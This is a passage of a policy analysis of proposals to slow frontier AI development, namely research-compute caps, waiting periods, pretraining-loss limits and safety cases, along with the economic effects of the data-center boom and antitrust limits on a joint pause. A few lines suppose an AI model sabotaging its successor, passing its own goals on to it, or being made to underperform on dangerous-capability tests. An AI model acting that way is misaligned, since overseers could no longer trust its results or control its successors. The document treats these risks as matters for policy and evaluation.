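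The customers' share of computing has a loophole too. A lab could sell computing to a friendly company that used it to produce training data, then buy the data. To close it, labs would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations, and outside auditors would have to check that they complied.

### Why half the research share doesn't mean half the speed

Gan's model can be used to calculate how much AI would be delayed if a smaller share of compute went to capability research. It covers the takeoff period, which lasts 18 months at full speed, with half of all compute going to that research.

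A lab has to do the same total amount of research however fast it goes. Its pace depends on the square root of its research compute, so it needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast. Total compute doubles every six months, which doubles the research capacity of a lab with a fixed share every year. Over T months, a lab with research share x therefore does an amount of research proportional to √x · (2^(T/12) − 1). Setting this equal to the amount done in 18 months at a 50% share gives

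2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) · (2^(18/12) − 1)

For a 25% share, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or about 3.59, so T = 12 · log₂(3.59), or 22.1 months. Halving the research share adds about four months to the takeoff instead of doubling its length. With a 15% share, the right-hand side is 4.34 and the takeoff lasts 25.4 months.

A lab with half its research compute still works at 71% of full speed, partly because the last chips a lab adds help least. At that pace, 18 months of work would take 25.5 months if compute never grew.

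Growth in compute shortens the delay further. Six months after halving the share of compute it uses for research, a lab has as much research compute as it started with, because its total compute has doubled. From then on, it follows the full-speed path six months late, but with the benefit of the research it did in those six months. The delay therefore cannot exceed six months, however long the takeoff lasts. For a cut from 50% to 15%, the limit is 10.4 months.

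Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI does most of the work of improving AI, by about a year. Their estimate is longer than the 7.4 months from Gan's formula partly because their cap begins in January 2027, so it could also slow the research leading up to the explosion. The lab in their example also starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, so the cap would require a larger cut.

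Modest changes to Gan's assumptions are enough to produce a one-year delay. Each row below keeps the full-speed takeoff at 18 months:

| Assumptions | Takeoff with a 15% share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's | 25.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Research share is 64% before the cap | 27.1 months | 9.1 months |
| Compute doubles every year instead of every six months | 28.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Both changes | 30.4 months | 12.4 months |

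The timing of the delay may matter as much as its length. In Gan's model, cutting the share to 15% adds 6.8 months to the first half of capability growth but less than three weeks to the second half. Gan places three quarters of the danger from full-speed development in that second half. The AI Futures Project sees the same weakness in any constant percentage, because time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research.

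A cap on the amount of research compute would avoid this problem. If a lab cut research to 15% of its compute and then bought no more research chips, however many it added for customers, the takeoff would last about 58 months instead of 25, by Gan's equations. A percentage cap would have to halve every six months to have the same effect, falling to 7.5% after six months and 3.75% after a year. A law that kept the cap at 15% would bring a much shorter delay.

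### Making new models wait

A waiting period is a set time during which a new model may not be used to help build its successors. Amodei suggests an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version, in which only models at least nine months old could help with AI research.

Suppose a lab has just finished a model, B, but must wait two months before using it to help build the next one, C. Building C would take six months with the help of the older model, A, or four months with B. During the wait, the lab does a third of the work with A. The rest takes another 2.7 months with B, so C arrives about 20 days late. If B could cut the work to one month, C would arrive 50 days late. The model after C would then start late and face its own wait, so the delays add up.

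Requiring a lab to wait before using a new model for its own research would slow development only slightly while AI contributes little to that research, and more as AI takes over more of the work. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself have less reason to object to the waiting period, because on their view it would delay labs very little. The wait would also give the public a chance to use a model before the lab relies on it for research, and would delay the point at which a badly aligned model could sabotage its successor.

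An auditor would have to decide whether a model was helping with AI research or doing other work, such as testing or safety work. A lab might also avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, because Amodei's wording covers models with "significantly greater capabilities".

### Comparing the estimates

Dean and Larsen's colleague Lifland has estimated the effect of several waiting periods, as well as Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks:

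| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers kept working during the six weeks and could apply what they learned to the run. If methods improve at the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a run that starts six weeks later needs about 19% less compute to reach the same capability.

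Anthropic has so far agreed to the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so the weeks in the table depend on whether it continues. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small, an assumption Lifland calls generous. All of Lifland's figures are medians with a wide range of possible results, and Dean and Larsen call their one-year figure a rough estimate.

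Everyone who made these estimates works at the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. If AI can't do that until 2032, a 60-day wait imposed in 2027 would have little effect for years, while a compute cap would slow research from the start. The group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it may be inclined to judge other people's proposals too weak. But Dean and Larsen criticize their own proposal too, because they think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to prepare stronger rules.

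The order of the estimates is easier to trust than their sizes, because the measures affect different amounts of work. A cap takes chips away from all capability research, a waiting period only withholds the newest assistant, and delaying one training run lets nearly all other work continue.

### How much AI already speeds up research

A waiting period works only to the extent that AI is speeding up research. The best evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index (AECI). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

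Other ways of analyzing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may therefore have been faster than its own index showed, or its models may be less tuned to standard tests than other companies' models.

According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic's redactions make the cause harder for outsiders to check than the speed.

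*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up, so methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must become four to nine times as productive. Easy ideas then run out faster, which might push the figure to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

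Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the faster progress to AI. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Anthropic may also have bought more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor and C is research compute. Under this formula, progress doubles if researchers' productivity and research compute both double. With no extra compute, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double progress.

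If labs expand labor and compute together, labor gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute and leaves 20% unexplained. The split assumes that a lab can keep adding chips at a constant cost. This probably isn't true, since Anthropic has been paying far more for short-term compute. But the cost of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80%.

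Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors limits on research compute. The case for a cap is good even if METR is right, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. Cutting research compute from 50% to 15% of a lab's total leaves 30% of the original amount. If only experiments shrink, progress slows to 58% of its former pace under Tadepalli's formula. If AI does nearly all the research labor and that labor shrinks by the same proportion, progress slows to 30%. Dean and Larsen's cap covers compute for both experiments and AI labor, so the case for it doesn't depend on knowing which matters more.

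The dispute matters more for waiting periods, which directly affect only AI labor. But the smaller share Tadepalli attributes to AI may understate their effect. A lab buys the extra chips because AI has given it more ideas to test, so with weaker assistants it would have less use for the chips.

AI assistance may have contributed even less to Anthropic's speedup. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later, so Anthropic may have just adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

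### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki published a measure of OpenAI's progress that leaves out reinforcement learning altogether, and proposed that labs use it to set common limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of

−ln(probability given to the correct token)

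A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39, and one that always gives it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two models have perplexities of 4 and 2. Their uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among four and two equally likely tokens, respectively.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a small sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. This weakens nostalgebraist's explanation, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and so cannot have caused the change. It also suggests that OpenAI has sped up twice. However, the small sample limits the evidence, and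 the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it.

Under Pachocki's idea, labs would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. They would also use other measurements. He acknowledged that labs' loss figures are hard to compare, that loss does not measure what a model can do or reflect progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

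Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. He called loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to using it as a limit because it doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, because labs can change the figure by adjusting the training data or the format of the test, and because a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

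The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of his evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's models show a larger gap:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3, the most capable of the four, and banned GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved by late 2025. It would slow OpenAI more today, because pretraining has started improving quickly again.

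Kaplan's objection about manipulation is also sound. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case. A lab could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test would make its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but a lab could make subtler changes, such as altering how it divides text into tokens. Some of these changes would have legitimate uses, so an auditor might not be able to tell whether the lab was cheating.

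Larsen and his coauthors would still welcome a limit on loss, as long as a reasonable third party judged whether labs were keeping to it. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into an AI that can automate AI research. That possibility and Kaplan's worry about driving labs towards reinforcement learning are both reasons to limit other things as well. A compute cap, for example, would count chips used for either pretraining or reinforcement learning.

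A larger problem is that labs could keep inventing better pretraining methods that the limit stopped them from using. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also mentions this risk. If the limit ended or one lab broke it, capability could jump. Other ways of slowing development also let progress build up, because a lab can move its chips back to research when a cap ends, or have a stronger model ready when a waiting period ends. Such a jump cancels part of the delay, but labs and governments would still have had the extra time. Larsen and colleagues would reduce the problem by also limiting research on pretraining methods.

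Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure. Labs could also deliberately make a model do badly on tests for dangerous skills. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could usually detect this by training the model further on the same tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

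Honest evaluators can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra believes Anthropic has already passed it, while Anthropic told investors only that it might do so soon. METR's estimate of 1.9 can't settle the question because its range, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of the threshold. If such a threshold could stop a lab's research, lawyers would dispute even small differences in the estimate.

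### Approval by safety case

The other methods limit the speed of development, which is only loosely connected to how dangerous it is. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system's risk is below a set limit. A lab would have to make this argument before training or using a more capable model, and regulators would block the work if they were not convinced.

In its published proposals, the AI Futures Project described how a legal limit on risk from AI development might work. Several independent groups of assessors would get nearly the same access as employees and estimate the risk from each lab's plans for a coming period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below the limit. In the group's example, the risk averages 1% a month for each of three labs, counting only risks to humanity's existence. Together the labs would then have about a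 40% chance of causing such a catastrophe within 17 months. The group contrasts this with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A limit on risk rewards labs for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. Suppose a lab caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A compute cap would let the lab keep using that model with fewer chips, but a safety case requirement would make the lab withdraw the model or show that it had fixed the problem. Labs would also have a reason to choose designs that people can inspect, even if they cost more to run. Labs could move quickly when the evidence of safety was good, so the most dangerous work would be delayed the most.

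These advantages depend on accurate estimates of a risk that nobody has measured. Two careful assessors might put the risk of the same training run at 0.1% and 10%, and under almost any limit the first estimate would allow the run and the second would forbid it. Labs would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could press for high ones against a company it disliked. A compute cap is harder to abuse in this way because it sets the same percentage for everyone. The delay from a safety-case rule is also hard to predict, because it could range from none with lenient assessors to a pause with strict ones.

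The AI Futures Project at first considered safety cases the best way to slow development if governments had time to prepare for them. By December it thought they were the wrong method for now and preferred compute caps. Amodei still wants the government to be able to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland agrees that it should have that power, because the alternative is to trust each lab to judge its own risks.

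## Effects on the economy, now and under a slowdown

The data-center boom already affects people who have never used an AI model, through the price of phones and electricity, the interest on their mortgages and the value of their pensions. Whether a slowdown would ease any of these effects depends on what it restricts, since some proposals would leave nearly every chip running.

### How much of America's growth comes from AI

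The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Estimates of how much AI contributed to recent growth differ more than tenfold. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes about 1.3 percentage points of growth to AI investment (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). Goldman Sachs estimates about 0.1 points (方, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*, 2026).

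Most of the gap probably comes from imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, but the investment figure includes equipment from abroad, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 billion on a data center, including $70 billion on foreign chips and servers, investment rises by $100 billion but GDP rises by $30 billion.

The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. Analysts quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) put the subtraction at about 1.5 percentage points. The headline attributes lower American growth to these imports, which is misleading because the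 same equipment also raised the investment figure. Slok's 1.3 points is about what we would expect if he counted the investment but not the imports.

AI's true contribution in that quarter was somewhat above zero, since Chinn's figures leave out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs Americans. The quarter was also unusual. Kommersant links the surge in imports to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products, due on December 4, which gave companies a reason to buy early. James Hamilton's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) found that growth picked up mainly because businesses added to their inventories.

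In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported a much larger estimate, but for "AI-related developments", a wider category than investment. The wider category makes some sense if AI has also increased consumer spending by raising share prices. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) points out that consumer spending grew at a 3.8% rate while total wages, after inflation, had risen only 0.6% in a year, and thinks richer households were spending because their shares had gone up.

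AI spending adds to economic growth only if it keeps rising. A country that invests $600 billion in data centers one year and $600 billion the next gets no growth from that spending in the second year. Goldman expects the boost to growth to peak around the end of 2026 and then fade, with the big cloud companies' spending shrinking as a share of GDP. Bank of America expects five of those companies to spend 36% more in 2027 than in 2026. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless much of the extra money goes abroad.

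The boom also takes workers and money from other projects. Baker cites widespread reports of businesses that can't find construction workers, and notes that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. The deportation of many construction workers has made the shortage worse.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the use of AI models has had small effects on jobs and productivity so far. The recent rise in productivity mostly began before companies were using these models.

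### Memory, phones and computers

The effect on prices is clearer. According to Carollo and colleagues, demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other inputs, and these increases, together with more expensive software, have pushed up overall inflation. Computer prices had been falling for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, or about 3% over the three months.

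IDC, a market research company, says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's memory capacity. In forecasts that Android Authority reported on December 3, 2026, IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of phones and personal computers to fall by about 14%. It expects companies to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

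The average price can rise without any phone becoming more expensive. If half of the phones sold cost $150 and half cost $650, the average is $400. If the cheap ones then fall to 30% of sales at the same prices, the average rises 25%, to $500. So the 29% figure probably overstates how much more someone would pay for the same phone. But for someone who could only afford a $150 phone, losing that option is worse than a 29% price rise.

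### Electricity

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency projected that under governments' stated policies, their use will grow by almost 16% a year to reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency also expects delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment to slow this growth, so some planned data centers will not be built.

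A data center's effect on household electricity bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. If it does, the data center can lower bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. For example, if a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and customers buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours, they must pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost, but only 8.3 cents if a data center buys another 2 billion. If the grid has no spare capacity, someone has to pay for new plants and lines, and power becomes expensive for everyone until they are built.

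The second case has arisen in PJM, a power market that serves about 65 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. In 2025 its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that existing and expected data centers had added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay power plants for one year of guaranteed capacity. That is roughly $140 a person, though businesses pay much of it. The estimate covers all data centers, including those used for photo storage and film streaming rather than AI.

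### Borrowing and credit

The big cloud companies used to pay for data centers out of their profits. Their free cash flow has fallen 70% in a year, and outside investors now carry more of the risk. Fitzgerald gives the example of two data-center projects, in Louisiana and Texas, whose cost doesn't fully appear in Meta's capital spending. Together they are expected to cost $41 billion. Meta owns 20%, so other investors must supply the remaining amount, about $33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029.

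Smaller companies that rent out AI chips have less to fall back on. On November 5 the cost of insuring the debt of one of them, CoreWeave, reached a record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors buy this insurance through contracts called credit default swaps, and its price gives a rough idea of how likely they think a default is. If insuring $10 million of debt costs $600,000 a year, and a lender would get back 40% after a default, the price is fair when the yearly chance of default is 10%:

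6% ÷ (1 − 40%) = 10%

The true chance is usually lower, because insurers want a profit for taking the risk. A record at one heavily indebted company is a warning about similar companies, but it is weak evidence about banks or about lending to Google.

AI borrowing may also make other loans more expensive. The interest rate on ten-year American government debt rose by about one percentage point over the year to October. Baker reports a general view that AI spending caused most of this rise but isn't sure it is right, since investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher. War and expensive oil have also added to inflation. Mortgage rates rose by more than a point, and housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. On a 30-year loan of $400,000, going from 6% to 7% adds $263 to the monthly payment. If AI caused even half of the rise in mortgage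 rates, it is likely adding more to home buyers' mortgage payments than to their electricity bills.

### The fall in AI shares

AI shares began to fall in October 2026, and their worst day was November 5, after the midterm elections. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4% that day (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). During trading, Nvidia lost 9% and its competitor AMD lost 15%, and Reuters calculated that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value.

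Reporters gave several causes for the sell-off in AI stocks. Voters had backed limits on data centers, and CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a fear that governments could force pauses in construction. Analysts at the bank UBS thought such pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data-center capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. Investors also worried about financing and whether AI spending would pay off.

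Stocks kept falling after the election news was old. The Nasdaq 100 dropped more than 4% on November 25 (The Irish Times, 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*). By December 1 the S&P 500 had lost all its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*). Nvidia fell another 7% on December 4, and by then the main question was whether AI companies could earn enough to pay for the infrastructure they had ordered, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026).

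A fall in share prices leaves data centers intact, but it makes people spend less. Economists often assume that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. A $2 trillion loss would reduce yearly spending by about $60 billion, or 0.2% of American GDP, and by less if foreigners owned many of the shares.

### The build-out or the race?

Rivalry between frontier labs explains at most part of this. A chip uses the same memory and electricity whether or not its owner is racing, and Carollo and colleagues attribute the build-out to current and expected demand for AI services. Frontier model development used at most about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If rivalry accounted for 30% of that work, which is only a guess, ending the rivalry would free at most 7% or 8% of AI compute.

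This could still matter a great deal for memory, because manufacturers can't quickly make more. If AI takes half of all memory and needs 7.5% less, everyone else can buy 7.5% more. Buyers who respond weakly to price would buy the extra only after a large price cut. If a 10% cut normally raises their purchases by 5%, the price would have to fall by about 13%.

The calculation treats customer demand as separate from the race, but rivalry has increased demand by making AI cheaper, and cloud companies also compete with each other. Competition has also compressed the build-out into a few years. Memory makers and electric utilities could supply the same number of data centers over ten years with much less effect on prices for other customers, so the speed of construction probably causes more of the shortage than the amount of compute does.

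### Would a slowdown reduce spending?

A compute cap that limits only the share used for capability research need not reduce spending at all. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share of a lab's compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The lab would have 2.7 times as much computing to sell. If every lab did the same and had to find buyers for all of it, the price would depend on how strongly customers respond:

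| If a 1% price cut raises use by about | Price falls by | Labs' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | falls 63% |
| 1% | 63% | stays the same |
| 2% | 39% | rises 64% |

Customers would gain in every row, though in practice labs would leave some chips idle rather than cut prices by 86%. They also won't sell an answer for less than the cost of the electricity needed to produce it.

A cap on the share of computing used for research could also stop labs from buying more chips, depending on how much the chips would earn from customers. Suppose a lab would pay $20,000 a year for another chip, which is worth $30,000 to it for research and would earn $16,000 from customers. Under a 15% cap, each new chip is worth 0.15 × $30,000 + 0.85 × $16,000, or $18,100, so the lab stops buying. If the chip would earn $19,000 from customers, it is worth $20,650 and the lab keeps buying.

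The cap could even raise spending. To use 30,000 chips for capability research, a lab must have 200,000 in total, which gives it a reason to buy more chips to serve customers than it otherwise would. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would remove this incentive.

A cap on total compute would eventually cut spending, but companies have already signed contracts for years ahead. Google alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments. If a lab owes $20 billion a year for compute and a cap lets it use only 60%, it would pay $8 billion a year for chips it can't use. If it could rent those chips to companies outside the cap for 70% of what it pays, it would lose $2.4 billion a year. If the cap covered everyone, it would lose the full $8 billion. A lab with the right to cancel its contract could pass the loss to its compute provider, which may owe the money to a bank.

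Halting data center construction, as Sanders proposed, would protect the owners of existing data centers from new competition, so rents would probably rise. Labs would then pay more for each chip and buy fewer.

A waiting period adds a holding cost only if chips stand idle. Chips that cost $10 billion and last five years lose value at an average rate of $2 billion a year, so over 90 days they lose

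$10 billion × 90 ÷ (5 × 365) = about $490 million

Chips bought for $10 billion lose about $410 million in value over 90 days if they have the six-year life that Google reports for its servers. They would lose this value even if the lab used them, but the lab gets nothing for it if they stand idle. A lab that borrowed the $10 billion at 8% would also pay about $200 million in interest over the 90 days.

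Few chips would be idle, since the lab could still sell the new model and do research with older ones. If 5% of the chips were idle, the loss in value would be $25 million. Delaying the next model would cost more. If that model would add $5 billion a year to profits and arrives 20 days late, the lab loses about $270 million. When every lab waits, none loses customers to a rival in the meantime.

### How investors took the calls to slow down

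Investors had their first chance to react to Amodei's September essay on Monday the 14th. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded these changes that morning:

| Mostly sell chips | Change | Mostly buy chips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | more than −3% | Alphabet | almost +2% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | −5% to −6% | Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Main index of chip shares | almost −6% | Meta | about +1.4% |
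| | | Amazon | about −1.6% |

Some of the losses had shrunk by the close of trading. Nvidia ended the day down 3.3% and AMD down 4%, while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq lost only 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why the buyers might gain. If AI stops improving quickly, they can stop building and "digest what they have", and their cash flow rises. Amazon did this with warehouses after the pandemic. His explanation fits the idea that companies spend partly to avoid falling behind, since otherwise they could have stopped building without waiting for a slowdown. But it also fits the idea that customers would want less computing if models stopped improving.

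Other news that day makes the prices harder to interpret. Oil had passed $108 a barrel, the ten-year interest rate touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates. Such news would better explain a fall in all technology shares than a fall in chip makers while most of their largest customers rose.

Many investors didn't believe in the slowdown. Luria noted that no lab had stopped training. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters, in *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), that he would worry once customers started to cancel orders. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth thought a credible safety framework would make it easier to finance data centers that take decades to pay off. Technology analyst Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to use any pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up.

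The much larger fall in November came when investors feared limits on data centers themselves. This is roughly consistent with investors caring more about how many chips companies buy than about how fast models improve. But two episodes are too few to establish this, and in November investors also had doubts about financing and returns.

### What a slowdown would do to growth

No forecaster appears to have published an estimate of how much a slowdown in AI development would reduce economic growth. The figures above allow a rough estimate for the United States, excluding any later productivity gains from better AI.

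A cap on the research share, or a waiting period, would barely change growth as long as companies kept buying chips. If AI investment stayed at its present level instead of rising, the economy would lose the boost it now gets, which Goldman estimates at about 0.1 percentage points a year.

A sharp cut would do more harm. Goldman puts American AI investment at about $600 billion a year. If a third of that pays for American work and materials, halving the investment would remove $100 billion of production, or 0.3% of GDP. A $2 trillion fall in share values would lower GDP by another 0.2% by reducing household spending. Together these losses would be noticeable but much smaller than those in a typical recession. Defaults could make them much worse, while lower interest rates and a return of construction workers to housing could offset some of them.

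### Who would gain and who would lose

| | Cap on research share | Cap on total compute | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | More computing to sell, probably at lower prices | Lower spending later, but payments now for chips they can't use | Small loss |
| Cloud companies | Little change | Less rent, but more cash as they stop building | Little change |
| Lenders | Riskier if AI prices collapse | More defaults, especially where a data center has one tenant | Little change |
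| Chip makers | Could go either way | Large loss of orders | Little change |
| Electricity users | Little relief | Lower bills than otherwise | Little change |
| Buyers of phones and computers | Little relief | Cheaper memory | Little change |

People who use AI would gain most from a cap on the share of compute used for research, but would lose from a cap on total compute, which would make AI scarcer. Chip makers have the most to lose overall. Lenders who financed a building for a single lab would be in a weaker position than those who lent to Microsoft, which can find other tenants.

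Electricity users would wait longest for any benefit. Utilities recover the cost of new plants and lines over decades, and if a data center closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay its share. A contract would protect them if it required the data center's owner to pay for the connection whether or not it used the power. Phone buyers could benefit much sooner, from cheaper memory. Memory makers have a reason to expand while prices are high, and if their new factories opened just as a cap took effect, prices could fall below their level before the boom.

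## Whether companies could lawfully agree and be checked

A slowdown reduces risk most when every lab takes part. But if American labs arranged this among themselves, a court might treat it as an illegal conspiracy. They would also need a way to check that each lab was keeping its promises.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering the companies' reasons or whether the agreement might do some good. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to limit output.

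A joint pause in AI development looks a lot like the bakeries' agreement, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, because competitors would promise each other to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated this promise as a limit on output, it would condemn the pause without considering the dangers of AI.

Agreements about research can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American car makers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

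The risk depends on how labs design the pause. Felstead considers a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. The plan has several versions:

| Version | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low | The labs have no agreement |
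| Each lab hires the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Medium | One lab's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| The labs promise each other to pause | High | A court could call this a limit on output |

Binding promises, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause effective, but they also make it easier to challenge in court because they are evidence that an agreement exists.

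### Safety as a defense

Labs might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but they could still lose. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1978. It held that the engineers couldn't justify their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public.

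Labs that blamed the race for their carelessness would be making a similar argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never done business with the labs. But most people who would drive over a badly built bridge have never done business with its builders either. The labs might do better to argue that an agreement improves competition, for example because customers will buy more AI if they trust it.

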